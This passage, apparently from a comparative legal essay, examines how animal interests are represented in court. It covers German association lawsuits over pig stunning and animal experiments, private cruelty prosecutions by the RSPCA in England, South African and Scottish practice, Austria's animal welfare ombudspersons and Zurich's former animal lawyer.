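In March 2026 the Landestierschutzverband Niedersachsen, Lower Saxony's federation of animal welfare societies, sued the veterinary office in Vechta over the use of carbon dioxide to stun pigs before slaughter. Activists had filmed the procedure with hidden cameras in a slaughterhouse in Lohne. The pigs panic and struggle for breath before the gas makes them unconscious. Menschen für Tierrechte reports that 80% of German slaughterhouses use this method. The EU's food safety authority had concluded in 2004 and again in 2020 that pigs find carbon dioxide aversive and that slaughterhouses should replace it with alternatives such as argon or nitrogen. The association's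 chairman, Dieter Ruhnke, says it asked the office to prohibit the method and sued because the office did not.

This suit looks harder to win than the one over turkeys. The Leipzig court could apply a general duty because no specific rule on turkeys existed. For pigs, however, an EU regulation specifically permits carbon dioxide, and a German court cannot strike down EU law. If the judges doubted that the regulation was valid, they would have to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. A referral would also be the most direct way for the case to have the Europe-wide effect its supporters hope for.

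The association wants the veterinary office to withdraw its approval of the method, but in Lower Saxony it could win only a declaration. The suit was still pending in the summer of 2026.

The Deutscher Tierschutzbund is suing the federal government in Cologne without a statute of this kind to rely on. It brought the mandatory action because the 2026 budget contained no money for animal shelters, although the governing parties had promised support in their coalition agreement. The federation argues that Article 20a obliges the state to help pay for practical animal protection. Since no federal law exempts animal welfare associations from the own-rights rule, it presumably has to persuade the court that a state objective gives it an enforceable claim. That would depart considerably from how lawyers have usually read the article.

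### 472 mice in Berlin

Suits over animal experiments concern a different part of the Animal Protection Act. Anyone who wants to experiment on vertebrates needs a permit, and the authority must grant it if the statutory conditions are met. The central condition is that the experiment be indispensable (*unerlässlich*) for a permitted purpose such as basic research. The authority must start from current scientific knowledge, check whether another method could achieve the purpose, and decide whether the expected pain, suffering or harm is ethically justifiable given the research's purpose.

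In March 2023 Berlin's state office for health and social affairs allowed a researcher at the Charité, the city's university hospital, to inject cells from a glioblastoma, a brain tumour, into the brains of 472 anaesthetised mice. The researcher wanted to understand what an enzyme called CD13 does as the tumour develops. After 22 days the researcher kills the mice and removes their brains. An animal protection association brought a declaratory action. The court did not name the association, but Die Vegionale's *Gericht lässt Versuch an 472 Mäusen zu* (2026), a magazine article based on the court's press release, suggests that it was Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a doctors' group that had reported filing two such actions in October 2023.

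On 25 November 2026 the court held that the experiment was indispensable and dismissed the suit. The judges considered the research interest great because glioblastoma is always fatal, median survival after diagnosis is 15 months, and there is little treatment. They adopted the authority's rating of the burden on the mice as medium and concluded that the research interest outweighed the animals' welfare. They also found that the authority had plausibly explained why no scientifically recognised alternative was available. They seem to have tested this explanation rather than made their own inquiry. They did consider alternatives, however, so Die Vegionale's headline goes too far in saying that the court allowed the experiment without checking them.

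The experiment had started in the summer of 2023, according to *Tierschutzverband scheitert mit Klage gegen Charité-Untersuchungen an Mäusen*, an AFP report reprinted by Unternehmen-Heute. A declaratory action does not halt the experiment it challenges, so the work continued while the court considered the case. That took more than three years, about fifty times as long as each mouse spends in the study, so a judgment for the association would have come too late for most or all of the animals. A favorable ruling could still affect later permits, since the association can still try to take the case to the higher administrative court.

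### The macaque researcher in Bremen

The dispute over brain research on macaques in Bremen started again in 2023, after the researcher had won in the Federal Administrative Court in 2014. He controls how much the monkeys drink so that they learn to perform visual tasks. The monkeys sit in a chair while a surgically attached holder keeps their heads still and electrodes in their brains record activity. His latest permit was due to expire at the end of November 2023, and he applied to continue for five more years with the 16 macaques he already had and ten new ones.

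The authority refused the application because it considered the burden on the monkeys severe or worse and the likely gain in knowledge low. The university's animal welfare officer and the commission that advises on experiments had both supported the application. The researcher filed an objection and asked the administrative court for interim relief, and in April 2024 the court ordered the authority to let him continue for the time being. The authority commissioned further expert reports and rejected his objection in May 2025. He then filed a new lawsuit and another urgent application, and on 2 March 2026 he largely won again. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's *Beschluss 5 V 3101/25* (2026) allows him to continue until five months after he receives the judgment in the main case, unless the refusal becomes final sooner. He may acquire and train new monkeys but not operate on them.

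Ordinarily, someone who asks for such an order has to show that they probably have a right to what they want and that the matter is urgent. The court instead weighed the consequences. It reasoned that the constitution's guarantee of effective legal protection can require this if an applicant faces serious harm that a later judgment could not undo and the facts cannot be settled in time. It compared the harm of wrongly stopping the research with the harm of wrongly allowing it. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's press release on the decision, *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (2026), the judges considered the damage to the research graver. On the evidence they had, they could not rate the burden on the monkeys as more than medium.

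The judges lacked evidence because they found fault with much of what the authority had gathered. In 2024 they rejected one expert's report on the animals' suffering because her role as a manager in an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments gave reason to fear bias. They also found that the state's animal welfare commissioner had not shown that her method of scoring the burden on the animals was scientifically sound. Nobody had commissioned a report on the importance of the research. The authority then obtained one, along with a more detailed version of the commissioner's report and an analysis of findings from five dead monkeys. In 2026 the judges still thought they had too little evidence to weigh one side against the other.

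### Whether the right to sue removes the imbalance

Associational standing is supposed to let courts correct decisions that are too lax on animal users as well as those that are too strict. It did so to some extent in Berlin, where no association could have asked a court to decide whether the mouse experiment was lawful before the state passed its statute in 2020. The association lost on the merits, but that does not count against associational standing, because a right to sue does not guarantee success and research on an untreatable cancer is a strong case for a permit.

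The association's lawsuit is better judged by what it could have won, which was less than the researcher won in Bremen. He obtained an order that let him work during the dispute. No action available to the association would by itself have stopped the experiment, and at best it could have obtained a statement about the past. An association also cannot easily use the reasoning that helped the researcher, because that reasoning rests on a constitutional guarantee for people whose own rights are at stake. An association suing under a state statute does not assert a right of its own, so killing a mouse, though as irreversible as ending a research project, is not an irreversible harm to the association.

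The courts also appear to have examined the authorities' evidence more rigorously in Bremen than in Berlin. The Berlin court accepted a plausible explanation from the authority as enough to support a permit, while the Bremen court found a series of expert reports insufficient to support a refusal. This is weak evidence of a double standard, because the cases involved different animals and research, and the Bremen decision was provisional. But if the pattern held more widely, officials would still find a permit easier to defend than a refusal, even in states where both can be challenged in court.

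Animals have sometimes been protected without an association lawsuit. The well-resourced authority defended the macaques by refusing permits, and has fought the researcher in court on and off since 2008. The judges spared the ten new monkeys surgery, although no animal welfare association was a party. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Professorin will Mäuse aneinander nähen* reports that in August 2026 the administrative court in Cologne dismissed the suit of a malaria researcher from Bonn who had been refused permission to sew mice together. But that case arose in North Rhine-Westphalia, where no association could have challenged the experiment if the authority had approved it.

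The right to sue has achieved more in farm cases, since in six states an association can seek an order requiring the authority to act. The turkey case could not have been brought without it. Even then, delay favours the keeper because it preserves the existing conditions, which are usually what the association objects to. A farmer who contests a veterinary order can generally carry on as before until the dispute is over, unless the authority has made the order enforceable at once. The farm also carries on as before while an association challenges the authority's failure to act.

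Giving associations a rescissory action against experiments would shift the harm caused by delay from the animals to the researchers. If the Berlin suit had suspended the permit, the researcher would have lost three years of work on an experiment that the court then found lawful. A narrower reform would let associations apply for interim relief and have the court weigh the consequences, as the Bremen judges did. The court could then allow most of a project and hold back the most harmful parts, such as surgery on new animals. The Berlin association might well have lost that application too, because the judges rated the tumour research so highly, but the court would have ruled while the mice were alive.

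### The flood of lawsuits that opponents predicted

Animal welfare groups brought seven cases in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, before its law expired. That was about one for each recognised organisation, and far fewer than opponents of the law had predicted.

The turkey case suggests why. It took almost nine years, three levels of court and, by Haferbeck's account, hundreds of pages of submissions and expert reports. A small association cannot run many suits like that at once, and some will fail. The court in North Rhine-Westphalia rejected the complaint about goose pulling, the one in Berlin rejected the complaint about mice, and the turkey suit succeeded only after a loss in Stuttgart. These are among the cases that attracted attention, so they are a poor guide to how often associations win overall, but they do show that a suit can take a lot of work with no assurance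 of success.

The number of suits is a poor measure of their effect. The turkey suit undermined the standard a whole industry relied on, while seven suits about seven badly run farms might change very little. An industry that opposes association suits therefore has more reason to worry about a single suit that reaches the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig than about how many are filed.

### Objections from researchers and farmers

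Lawmakers limited associations to declaratory actions in response to scientists' fear of delay. The limit worked in Berlin, where the courts did not delay the experiment. A researcher could still object to spending three years under a permit that a court might declare unlawful, and to the effect of such a declaration on later projects. The uncertainty is a real burden, though a modest one compared with a halt. The effect on later projects is the purpose of the suit, because if a permit was unlawful, the authority should not issue more like it.

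Farmers have a stronger case when they complain about uncertainty. Those who built turkey barns to the 2013 benchmarks followed the only national figures available, and now learn that these do not settle what the law requires. Official vets have also asked for clear rules. But section 2 already bound turkey farmers before the suit, and the uncertainty exists largely because successive federal governments never turned it into a regulation. The Leipzig court also gave farmers some protection by requiring veterinary offices to justify each order with evidence from the farm concerned.

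The turkey producers' association wants uniform rules across the EU, so that farms can meet welfare requirements and stay profitable, and German producers can compete on equal terms. Its concern is reasonable, because if stricter housing rules make German turkey meat more expensive and shops import cheaper meat from countries with lower standards, some of the suffering moves abroad instead of ending. Lower Saxony's government agreed that a European solution would be better for competition, but replied that the law already protects birds in German barns and that authorities may not postpone enforcement until the EU acts.

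## Private prosecution of animal cruelty

Even where a German association can sue the veterinary office over an overcrowded pig farm, it cannot prosecute the farmer. German law allows private prosecution only for a short list of offences, such as trespass and insult, which does not include animal cruelty. England and Wales have no statute on association suits for animals, but a charity there can privately prosecute the farmer.

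A private prosecution is a criminal case that a person or charity brings instead of the state. Like a state prosecutor, the private prosecutor chooses the charges, presents the evidence and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court can pass the same sentence whoever prosecutes.

Someone who reports a crime does not control whether it is prosecuted, since the police or the state prosecutor may decide to do nothing. Some countries let outsiders join a state prosecution as a civil party. In France, for example, an animal protection association that has existed for at least five years can join cruelty cases this way. It takes part in the trial and can claim damages, but the public prosecutor argues for the sentence.

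### The right to prosecute in England and Wales

Until the 1800s, the victim of a crime in England usually had to prosecute the offender or let the matter drop, according to *The RSPCA and Private Prosecutions*, a 2021 article by the law firm EMM Legal. The state gradually took over most prosecutions, and the Prosecution of Offences Act 1985 set up the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to handle them. Section 6(1) of that Act kept the common-law right of anyone to bring a prosecution.

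According to its official notes, the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, the main statute on cruelty, does not limit private prosecutions and also gives local authorities a power to prosecute. A private prosecutor therefore needs no official recognition and no injury of its own. Because English law treats a crime as a wrong against the public, the prosecutor does not have to show whose right the breach violated, the question on which most German claimants fail.

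The Act protects vertebrates, and its best-known offence, in section 4, is causing unnecessary suffering. *Offences Involving Domestic and Captive Animals*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, lists what prosecutors must prove: that the defendant's act or failure to act caused a protected animal to suffer, that the suffering was unnecessary, and that the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that the conduct would probably cause suffering, so negligence is enough. Other sections cover mutilation, docking dogs' tails, poisoning and animal fights. All these offences carry up to five years in prison.

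Section 9 is more useful for the 900 pigs. It requires whoever is responsible for an animal to take reasonable steps to meet its needs, including suitable housing, and it applies even if nobody can show that the animal suffered. In 2013 the High Court called this a purely objective standard, so a farmer who sincerely thought the pens were fine could still be guilty. Unlike Germany's lawmakers, Parliament made it a crime to breach the general welfare duty, which gives private prosecutors more grounds for bringing a case. However, only magistrates can try a section 9 offence, and the penalties are lower.

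Forster (2019), in *Prosecuting under Animal Welfare Legislation*, describes how a case begins:

1. The prosecutor applies in writing to a magistrates' court for a summons, which orders the defendant to appear. The application has to identify the offence, outline what the defendant did and show that the case is in time.
2. The prosecutor must disclose all relevant information to the court, including anything that weakens the case.
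3. A magistrate checks that the alleged offence exists in law and that its essential ingredients appear to be present. If so, the magistrate should issue the summons unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as a vexatious application.
4. The case then goes to trial. A jury in the Crown Court may try the more serious offences.

The third step is the closest thing English law has to a standing test here, and it concerns the accusation much more than the person making it.

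### Time limits and the *Lamont-Perkins* ruling

Magistrates can ordinarily try a minor offence only if the prosecutor starts the case within six months of it. Cruelty often comes to light later than that, and vets need time to examine the animals. Section 31 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* therefore allows up to three years from the offence, provided that the prosecutor starts the case within six months of learning of evidence they think is sufficient. A certificate signed on the prosecutor's behalf is conclusive evidence of the date they learned of it.

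In *Lamont-Perkins v RSPCA* (2012), a woman whom the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals had prosecuted for cruelty argued that only state prosecutors could use section 31. Her argument had some force, because a defendant can ask the High Court to review a public body's decisions but had no such remedy against a charity, so a charity's certificate might escape any check. The High Court ruled against her, holding that "the prosecutor" means anyone who starts a prosecution under the Act. It also held that the magistrates trying the case could decide whether the prosecution was brought in time and whether to treat the certificate as conclusive.

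The ruling can give a charity much more time to prosecute. If an owner leaves a horse to starve in January, an inspector finds it in June, and a vet's report supplies the missing evidence in August, section 31 gives the charity until February to prosecute. Under the ordinary rule, the time would have run out in July.

The CPS guidance cites a 2022 decision, *DPP v Cook and Snowden*, in which the High Court allowed only three grounds for challenging a certificate: it is not in the proper form, it contains an obvious error, or it is fraudulent. A defendant who argues only that the prosecutor had enough evidence months earlier is therefore unlikely to succeed.

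### When the state can take over

The CPS applies two tests before it prosecutes. The evidence must offer a realistic prospect of conviction, and prosecution must be in the public interest, which depends on factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's circumstances and whether prosecution would be proportionate. No law obliges a private prosecutor to apply either test, but the RSPCA has chosen to apply both, according to its *Prosecutions policy*.

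Under section 6(2) of the 1985 Act, the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, can take over any private prosecution and continue or stop it. A private prosecutor who ignores the two tests therefore risks having the case stopped, but only if the CPS finds out about it. Nobody has to notify the CPS, which usually learns of a case only when the defendant asks for a review. The Ministry of Justice's *Oversight and regulation of private prosecutors in the criminal justice system consultation* (2025) reports that the CPS took over and stopped 20 of the 32 cases referred to it in 2023–24, and continued none. Those 32 were presumably among the most doubtful, since someone had complained about them, so the proportion is no guide to private prosecutions in general.

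The Crown Prosecution Service's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Request* (2020) shows that it took over only three RSPCA prosecutions in five years, while the charity was securing convictions against hundreds of people a year. This may be because the RSPCA selected its cases carefully, or because defendants didn't know that they could ask for a review.

### The RSPCA's record

The RSPCA, founded in 1824, was prosecuting cruelty before England had a modern police force. The RSPCA's *Our role in animal cruelty prosecutions* states that it prosecuted 585 people in 2025, with a 94% success rate, and brings about 85% of all prosecutions under the Animal Welfare Act. Fewer than 1% of the cruelty complaints it receives lead to a prosecution, because it prefers to advise or warn owners.

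The 85% figure is plausible, but nobody outside the charity can easily check it. When a member of parliament asked in April 2025 how many cases the RSPCA had brought under the Act, a minister replied that the government did not record this (Parallel Parliament, *Animal Welfare*, 2025). An independent reviewer put the share at roughly 80% in 2014, so the charity has probably done most of this work for a long time.

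The number of cases seems to have fallen. Forster cites the RSPCA's report for 2018, in which the charity secured convictions against 747 people, more than it prosecuted in 2025. Its success rate was 92.5%, compared with 83.7% for the CPS. This comparison, which RSPCA supporters often make, means less than it seems to because the CPS handled nearly half a million prosecutions of every kind, including many in which the only witness was a frightened victim. A prosecutor that selects a few hundred cases with veterinary evidence ought to win more often. The RSPCA's rate does count against the idea that it regularly prosecutes people on flimsy evidence.

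### Investigating without powers

The RSPCA's uniformed inspectors have no police-like powers, though many people assume they do. According to an RSPCA briefing, its officers cannot remove an animal from its owner on their own authority, issue an improvement notice that the owner must obey, or enter a building unless the police have a warrant. Local authorities, the police and the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency hold the powers to investigate.

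The charity is only partly independent of the state, because it needs evidence to prosecute and may need the police to obtain it. If the police are too busy to attend, an inspector may have to leave a suffering dog behind a locked door, and there may be no case to bring. The charity wants powers to issue binding notices, take animals into its possession, and go onto private land in an emergency, such as when a horse has collapsed in a field. It does not want to enter homes without the police, because of the danger to its staff and because police involvement gives the public some independent oversight.

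Farms are harder still, since much of the activity on them is indoors. The charity's policy is to refer cases about animals on commercial farms to the local trading standards department, the council office that enforces many rules on businesses, and to consider prosecuting only if that department declines. Prosecuting then requires approval at a further level. Forster describes safeguarding domesticated animals as the charity's main aim, while councils and government agencies do most of the enforcement on farms and in slaughterhouses. The 585 prosecutions are therefore weak evidence that private prosecution would help the 900 pigs.

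### The objection to one charity having several roles

The main objection to the RSPCA's position is that the same organisation investigates suspects, decides whether to charge them, campaigns for changes in the law and raises money from the public. The other three activities could each distort the decision to prosecute. Investigators who have spent months on a case tend to believe in it, which is why England separated police investigation from the decision to prosecute when it created the CPS. A campaigner may want a trial for the publicity. A charity that depends on donations may want to be seen punishing cruelty, or may prefer not to prosecute a business partner.

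The argument became heated after 2012, when the RSPCA secured convictions for illegal hunting against members of the Heythrop Hunt, with which David Cameron, then prime minister, had reportedly ridden. The charity spent £326,000 on the case, according to MRCVSonline's *RSPCA urged to reposition its role as prosecutor*. It then commissioned a review from Stephen Wooler, a former chief inspector of the CPS.

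Wooler (2014), in *The independent review of prosecution activity of the RSPCA*, found the objection partly justified. The charity's campaigning and commercial work did not always fit comfortably with prosecuting, and some of its cases had achieved little or had targeted very vulnerable people. He advised it to limit its role in cases where its interests were most likely to conflict, such as those about animal sanctuaries, some hunts, and farms that paid to use its welfare label. He thought it had spent more than it needed to on prosecuting the Heythrop Hunt, but he did not think the prosecution itself had been wrong, because many people doubted that the police and the CPS were willing to enforce the hunting ban.

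Wooler also concluded that no other body could take over the charity's work and that its contribution was "too valuable to be lost". He wanted the government to give the RSPCA official powers and make it accountable for how it used them. He criticised public authorities for being too ready to leave animal welfare, and its cost, to the charity. If he is right, private enforcement makes up for a lack of public enforcement but also helps to prolong it, since a council that can rely on a charity has less reason to hire inspectors.

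In November 2016, Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee went further and recommended that the RSPCA stop prosecuting and become a specialist agency that reports cases to the CPS. Local Government Lawyer's *RSPCA retains prosecution powers despite parliamentary criticism* quotes the committee as saying that the existing model did not separate prosecution sufficiently from investigation, campaigning and fundraising. A good record in court would not have answered this structural concern, because even a fair prosecutor can look biased if it also runs campaigns, and defendants and the public have to be able to trust the decision to prosecute.

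The RSPCA replied that it had nearly 200 years of experience and a 92% success rate, and that donations paid for the work. Five other large animal charities supported it in a statement that MRCVSonline published just before the committee's report. They expected the change to harm thousands of animals and doubted that any other body could take over the prosecutions. The government responded that it saw no need to make the charity an official prosecuting authority, and the RSPCA continued to prosecute.

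The charity has since introduced some of the separation its critics asked for. Its prosecutions department is independent of its inspectors, lawyers in private practice conduct the cases, and a panel of outside professionals reviews a selection of decisions and publishes the findings. Cases about traditional hunts go to the police first. These safeguards address the concern about investigators judging their own work better than the concern about campaigning, because the department still belongs to a charity whose purpose is to prevent cruelty. They are also voluntary, so another charity could prosecute without any of them.

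### A charity that misused the right

Animal Protection Services, a charity registered in 2019, prosecuted several pet owners for allegedly selling animals without a licence, but the courts dismissed the cases. Civil Society's *Trustees of charity that prosecuted animal abusers criticised by regulator* (2026) reports that in 2021 a judge criticised the charity for prosecuting with "no evidential basis" and "for wholly improper reasons and purposes". Judges were also concerned that the charity had a financial incentive to prosecute, according to Charity Times' *Regulator raises ‘significant concerns’ over animal charity’s prosecutions of pet owners*.

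The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the charity in 2022 and published its report on 12 November 2026, after the charity had closed. The Commission found misconduct or mismanagement, including poor records of why the trustees had decided to prosecute and a failure to manage conflicts of interest over pay.

The case shows that courts can recognise a bad prosecution, but sometimes only at a late stage. The magistrates who issued the summonses saw only the charity's side, and the owners had to go through a trial before anyone rejected the cases. The regulator's findings came five years after the judge's criticism. The RSPCA has the same legal right to prosecute as this much smaller charity, though it would be unfair to judge the RSPCA by the smaller charity's example.

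### The plan to hand cases to the CPS

On 28 January 2021 the RSPCA announced that it was exploring whether to transfer its prosecutions to the CPS after all. Parliament was about to raise the maximum sentence for cruelty from six months to five years, so some cases would go to the Crown Court. The charity was also increasingly investigating organised crime, such as puppy farming and cockfighting by violent gangs. Its chief executive, Chris Sherwood, thought that prosecuting such people was too great a responsibility for a charity.

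Almost six years later, the transfer has not happened. The RSPCA says it is still discussing the plan with the government and will keep prosecuting until there is an arrangement, as it did throughout 2025. The reasons for the delay are not public, but EMM Legal identified a likely obstacle at the start. The CPS takes cases from the police and other public bodies, not from charities, so the RSPCA's files would have to go through police forces that have many other crimes to deal with. This problem is real, although the firm has an interest in the matter because private prosecutions are part of its business. The firm expected prosecutions to fall as a result of the transfer.

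The Countryside Alliance, a rural campaign group that supports hunting, draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In its response to the government's 2025 consultation, it points out that the NSPCC, a children's charity, and the RSPB, a bird charity, both used to prosecute regularly and now pass evidence to the authorities. If the state can handle child abuse cases that began with a charity, it could presumably handle cases of neglected dogs too. The comparison shows that the state can take over prosecutions from a charity, but not that it would bring as many cases. Wooler found that public bodies treated animal welfare as more or less optional, and few police forces would treat child abuse that way.

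### New rules for private prosecutors

The government's interest in regulating private prosecutions came mainly from the Post Office scandal. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of innocent people who ran its branches, using false evidence from a faulty computer system, and for years no outside body noticed the pattern. In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice proposed a binding code, inspections, accreditation and a public register for organisations that prosecute. Its consultation names the RSPCA as one of the charities that bring private prosecutions.

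Under another proposal, an organisation that broke the code might lose its right to prosecute, or might need permission from the Attorney General or the Director of Public Prosecutions for each case. Requiring permission would protect defendants, but it would also let the state block cases that organisations bring because the state has failed to act. The ministry did not propose to restrict individuals who prosecute on their own behalf. On 10 June 2026 a minister said that the government was still considering the responses (Parallel Parliament, *Private Prosecutions*, 2026).

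Many private prosecutors can recover their costs from public funds, even when they lose, and the state often pays the costs of a defendant who is acquitted. The Countryside Alliance argues that this makes it too easy for a wealthy charity to take a weak case to court. The Victims and Courts Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows the government to set the rates at which private prosecutors recover costs, but does not set any rates itself.

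Critics in the House of Lords feared that low rates would discourage charities from prosecuting. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a record of the final Lords debate, describes a compromise under which the government must consult lawyers' professional bodies and others, and publish an assessment of the likely effects, before setting rates. The Conservative peer Lord Sandhurst called private prosecution a backstop for cases that the police and the CPS have no capacity to pursue, and put its cost to the public at 0.18% of the legal aid budget.

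His argument is an old one. In the 1970s the judge Lord Wilberforce described the right to prosecute privately as a safeguard against "inertia or partiality on the part of authority". JUSTICE's *Consultation on the oversight and regulation of private prosecutors* (2025), a response from a law reform charity, gives the example of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager murdered in London in 1993. His family prosecuted three suspects when the state did not. That prosecution failed, but the CPS later brought one of its own. The example supports keeping the right for cases the state neglects. It gives much less support to a charity bringing most of the prosecutions under an Act, because a safeguard of this kind is meant for exceptional cases. Moving the RSPCA's routine cases to the CPS while keeping section 6(1) would meet most of the objection, provided that the CPS took them.

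### South Africa and Scotland

South Africa gives its National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals the right to prosecute cruelty. The issue arose after the society's officers saw two camels slaughtered in a religious ritual and considered the killing cruel, but the public prosecutor declined to bring charges. In that situation, South African law allows a private person to prosecute only if they have a substantial interest in the case because of an injury they suffered individually. The rule did not cover organisations, and the society argued that excluding them was unconstitutional.

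In December 2016 the Constitutional Court decided for the society on narrower grounds. A separate rule lets bodies prosecute if a statute gives them the right, and the society's founding statute of 1993 allows it to bring legal proceedings connected with its functions. The court held that these proceedings include private prosecutions, so it did not need to rule on the constitutional question. Justice Sisi Khampepe wrote for a unanimous court that the law had moved from protecting human morals towards placing intrinsic value on animals as individuals.

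This arrangement is closer to the German system of recognised associations than to the English system, in which anyone may prosecute. A statute empowers the society to prosecute but gives no such power to an unrelated animal charity. Before the society can prosecute, it must also consult the public prosecutor, who must give up the state's own right to prosecute the offence. An uncooperative prosecutor could therefore still make prosecution difficult.

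Private prosecutions in Scotland require the permission of the High Court, which has granted it only a handful of times in more than a century. The Scottish SPCA, a separate charity from the RSPCA, passes its evidence to the procurator fiscal, the local public prosecutor, rather than prosecuting owners itself. It has powers that the RSPCA lacks, including the power to seize animals and issue binding notices. The RSPCA can prosecute owners in England but needs the police to seize an animal.

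Scotland ought to be a good test of whether charities need to prosecute. RSPCA Cymru (2018), the charity's Welsh arm, told a commission on justice in Wales that Scottish animal cases have to compete with every other prosecution for public money. The Countryside Alliance replies that nobody has suggested that Scotland enforces its animal welfare laws less effectively. Neither supports its claim by comparing how many offenders each system convicts per complaint. That comparison would help settle the matter, but it would have to allow for the Scottish charity's greater powers to collect evidence.

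### What a conviction cannot do

If a charity in England prosecuted the farmer with 900 pigs and won, the court could impose a fine, take the pigs away and ban the farmer from keeping animals. A ban protects future animals as well as punishing the farmer, and no German association can obtain one by suing a veterinary office. But the court could not order the council to inspect the farm next door, because the council would not be a party to the case and failing to inspect is not an offence under the Animal Welfare Act.

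Private prosecution is also a poor way to challenge practices that the law permits. The Act does not apply to lawful experiments under a licence, so nobody could use it to contest a permit like that for the 472 mice in Berlin. In farming cases, a court deciding whether suffering was unnecessary must consider whether the farmer complied with the relevant legislation and official codes. In the 1980s Peter Roberts, the founder of the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, prosecuted a priory in Sussex that kept veal calves in narrow crates. He lost before the magistrates and again in the High Court in 1985. The crates disappeared because the government banned them by regulation from 1990, after a campaign the trial had helped to publicise.

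The German turkey case would have been difficult to win as a prosecution for a similar reason. The court in Leipzig could find the industry's benchmarks inadequate without punishing anyone for following them. A criminal court would have had to convict a particular farmer, and judges are understandably reluctant to convict someone for keeping birds the way almost everyone else did. In England, a charity that objects to a rule, or to a regulator's failure to enforce one, has to seek judicial review of the public body's decision rather than bring a prosecution.

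## Public officials appointed to represent animals

Some governments have created official advocates, either public offices or court-appointed lawyers, to represent animals' interests in proceedings. Every Austrian state has one. The Swiss canton of Zurich had one until the end of 2010, and judges in Connecticut appoint volunteers case by case. The RSPCA, by contrast, pays for its own prosecutions and often depends on the police for evidence.

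An official advocate argues for animals before whoever makes the decision. The advocate does not enforce the law, which is the job of an inspectorate such as a German veterinary office, and an inspectorate has to consider the keeper's interests as well as the animals'. An advisory commissioner may argue for animals just as forcefully as an official advocate, but cannot bring or join a case. A next friend sues in the animal's own name, whereas an official advocate appears as the holder of an office, so the court does not have to decide whether an animal can be a party.

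### Austria's animal welfare ombudspersons

Section 41 of Austria's Animal Protection Act requires each state to appoint an animal welfare ombudsperson (*Tierschutzombudsperson*). *§ 41 TSchG Tierschutzombudsperson*, on the legal database Jusline, gives the text in force since January 2025. Candidates need a degree in veterinary medicine, zoology, agricultural science or a comparable field, and extra training in animal welfare. Ombudspersons serve renewable five-year terms. Nobody may give them instructions, and the state can remove them early only for a stated reason.

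Ombudsmen in many countries investigate complaints and make recommendations, but the Austrian officials can do much more because they are parties to administrative proceedings under the Animal Protection Act and the Animal Transport Act. The authority has to hear them before it decides, let them see the whole file and send them the decision. They can appeal to the state's administrative court and then to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court. They are also parties to administrative penal proceedings, in which a district authority rather than a criminal court fines the offender. They have less power in a criminal court. Prosecutors must tell them who is suspected of cruelty, and they can ask to see the file, but section 41 gives them no right to appeal.

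The first ombudspersons had a weaker position. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2008) held that the original Act did not make them parties to penal proceedings, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2009) ruled that they could not object to penal orders, which are fines that an authority imposes by a shortened procedure. Lawmakers responded by extending the office's powers, and in September 2022 they added transport cases.

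Lower Austria's ombudsperson, the vet Lucia Giefing, describes her office's work in *Tätigkeitsbericht NÖ Tierschutzombudsperson 2024* (2025), a report to the state government. She writes that the state gives the office its own budget line, which in 2024 paid for her, an administrator and a lawyer. That year the authorities sent her 517 penal orders and 240 penal decisions, and she or the lawyer argued for animal welfare at 67 hearings of the state administrative court.

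She contested very few of the penalties herself. In 2024 she objected in six penal cases. In five, the authority then punished a breach of the cruelty ban and raised the penalty. In the sixth, she objected only to the size of the fine, and the authority replied that it could not increase a fine after an objection. That rule is presumably meant to protect people who contest their own fines, and it is poorly suited to an official whose job is to argue that a fine is too low.

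Her five successful objections are fairly good evidence that the office changes outcomes, because in each case the same authority looked at the same facts twice and was stricter the second time. But five is a small number, and she no doubt picked strong cases. She has also influenced decisions other than fines. When she asked an authority to reconsider the case of an animal haulier with several final convictions for welfare offences, it withdrew the haulier's licence and certificate of competence. But she declined to endorse six applications to slaughter without stunning for religious reasons, and the authorities approved all six because the law allows the practice.

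The system also depends on authorities telling her about cases. Prosecutors informed her of 51 cruelty cases in 2024, and she learned of another 16 only through related administrative proceedings. Sometimes she first heard of a case when the state court summoned her to the hearing. She writes that her work as a party to cases leaves almost no time for anything else.

If the 900 pigs lived in Lower Austria, Giefing could not enter the farm or order the farmer to do anything. She would not have had a say in a welfare permit either, since ordinary livestock farms do not need one. She could report the farm to the district authority. If the authority opened penal proceedings, she would be a party with a right of appeal, which would put her in a stronger position than a German association. If it never opened any, she would probably have nothing to appeal against, because section 41 gives her appeals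 against decisions. She would then be in a weaker position than a German association, since a recognised one in Saarland could sue over that kind of inaction.

### Zurich's animal lawyer

In the late 1980s, campaigners in Zurich proposed letting animal protection organisations join cruelty prosecutions as parties. According to Tier im Recht (2007), a Swiss animal law foundation, a counter-proposal offered a single lawyer instead. In 1991, 83% of voters in the canton accepted the counter-proposal.

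A human victim has rights in a criminal case, such as the right to ask for evidence. When the victim is a dog, those rights go to its owner, who in most cruelty cases is the accused. Zurich's law gave these rights to a lawyer whom the cantonal government appointed from candidates nominated by animal protection organisations. The lawyer belonged to no authority and took no instructions. *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (Ellner, 2010) reports that the canton paid an annual fee of 70,000 francs for roughly half-time work.

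Antoine Goetschel, the third and last person to hold the post, took over in November 2007. He received the police reports, interviews and expert opinions in cruelty cases, and could question the accused, propose witnesses, and appeal if the authorities dropped a case or imposed too light a penalty. His account to the press after 99 days in the post, *Medienorientierung "99 Tage Tieranwalt"* (Goetschel, 2008), describes a case in which the police found a dog so starved that vets had to put it down. The authority dropped the case because the dog's shaggy coat might have hidden its condition from the people looking after it. Like Giefing, Goetschel sometimes learned of a case only when he received the decision to drop it, which left him little time to appeal.

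The office handled 92 to 190 cases a year in its last decade. Of the 145 cases Goetschel had in his first three months, 62% concerned dogs and 14% farm animals. About 90% involved minor offences.

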